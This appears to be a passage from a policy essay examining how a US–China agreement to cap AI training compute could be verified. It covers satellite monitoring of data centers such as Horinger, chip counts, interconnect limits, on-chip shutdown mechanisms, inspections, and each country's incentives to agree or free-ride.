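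The claim is right about methods, where what each country can see of the other is opposite. It is roughly right about total compute, though the difference is one of degree and neither side can count the other's chips well. Epoch AI publishes free estimates of the compute used by five leading labs, all American.

It is wrong about two rows, because each country can see little of how the other divides its chips between training and serving users, or of what models it is keeping back. The ratings also cover only public sources, and the US government may learn far more about China from spy satellites and intercepted messages than Epoch AI can.

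### Limits that outsiders could check

Suppose the two governments agreed to limit the training of very powerful models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of the technical options for verifying such a limit, starts from a compute threshold. A violation is possible only above this amount of compute, so everything above it needs checking. The threshold can be a total in FLOP or a speed in FLOP per second, and the choice greatly affects what an outsider can verify.

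A ban on new gigawatt data centers would be the easiest limit to check. The buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the first work on the shell to nearly full operation, which gives an observer plenty of warning. FAS recommends satellite images as one of several tools for this purpose. The images would be less useful if the limit gave builders a reason to hide their cooling equipment indoors.

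A cap on the chips at each site is harder to verify. Colossus 2 would clearly exceed a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but Horinger's estimated range is 36,000 to 141,000, so it could be under or over. Photographs could not settle an accusation that a site like Horinger had broken the cap. An inspector could count the chips, or Huawei and Nvidia could record where every chip they sell goes.

A cap on the size of a training run can't be checked from outside at all. At 40% of peak speed, Horinger would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in

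10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (81,000 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 million seconds,

or 18 days, and its fans would turn in the same way if it were answering chatbot questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to cheat: a government can disguise training as ordinary use, or split one run among several innocent-looking data centers. Better algorithms make the problem worse each year, because a run below the cap produces a stronger model than before.

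One proposal is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. This would hamper training much more than serving users, which chips can do in small groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the idea promising because connection speed is harder to fake than other simple measurements, but it lists many drawbacks. Work published by DeepSeek suggests another. Its engineers arranged the work so that chips compute while they wait for data, and concluded that slower connections need not slow the whole system. They measured the gains on running models rather than training them, but a treaty's limit would probably still have to be stricter to allow for such methods. The people drafting it can take this one into account because DeepSeek published it.

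Checking what the chips are doing requires access to the building or to the chips themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors monitor power, heat and network traffic. It also allows for on-chip mechanisms that would let an international council switch chips off remotely. If the inspectors still couldn't rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to power down the hardware, and the inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off.

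Washington and Beijing both seem very unlikely to let a foreign council switch off their best computers. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only whether the technology would work and leaves sovereignty aside. On-chip mechanisms also depend on the manufacturer, so Nvidia's cooperation would not cover Huawei's chips. Inspections are politically difficult too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to demand an inspection at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

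### A reason to agree or to free-ride

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. An outside study like the one of Horinger can help check correctness by showing whether a declared site is about the size its owner claims. Completeness is harder for Americans to check, because they would have to be confident that China had no undeclared site like Horinger. It would be easier for China to check in the United States, where a large secret data center would have to be hidden from local permit offices, investors and neighbors who opposed it.

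How much this matters depends on how high the limit is. One hidden site the size of Horinger could exceed a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under three weeks. Exceeding 10<sup>28</sup> would take it about five years, and by then somebody would probably have noticed the site or the chips would be obsolete. A high limit is therefore much easier to verify than a low one, but it permits much more powerful models.

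American openness gives China some reason to agree, because China could detect a large new American site without sending inspectors. But China already has that ability and gives up nothing for it. American labs can likewise read DeepSeek's papers without giving anything in return. Neither country will offer much in a negotiation for information the other already publishes.

Neither side has access to what the other's chips are doing, so the two could trade that access on fairly equal terms, with inspectors in Memphis in exchange for inspectors in Inner Mongolia. Americans would still have to ask for more, probably including Huawei's sales records, to be confident they knew about all the sites. China could reasonably object that it was being asked to reveal more than it would learn.

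The limit would also restrict American labs more than Chinese ones. LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4 each used about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in their main stage of training, a tenth of a 10<sup>26</sup> limit, while even the lowest estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more than three times the limit. China could agree to it without stopping the kind of work it has disclosed, but American labs would have to stop training models on Astra's scale. This gives Beijing a reason to agree and Washington a reason to refuse, unless American officials come to fear their own labs' next models more than losing the lead.

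An agreement that relied on information labs publish voluntarily might lead them to stop publishing it. Meituan and DeepSeek publish token counts partly to impress other engineers. If those counts became evidence of a violation, the labs could leave them out, as DeepSeek has already done with its chip-hours.
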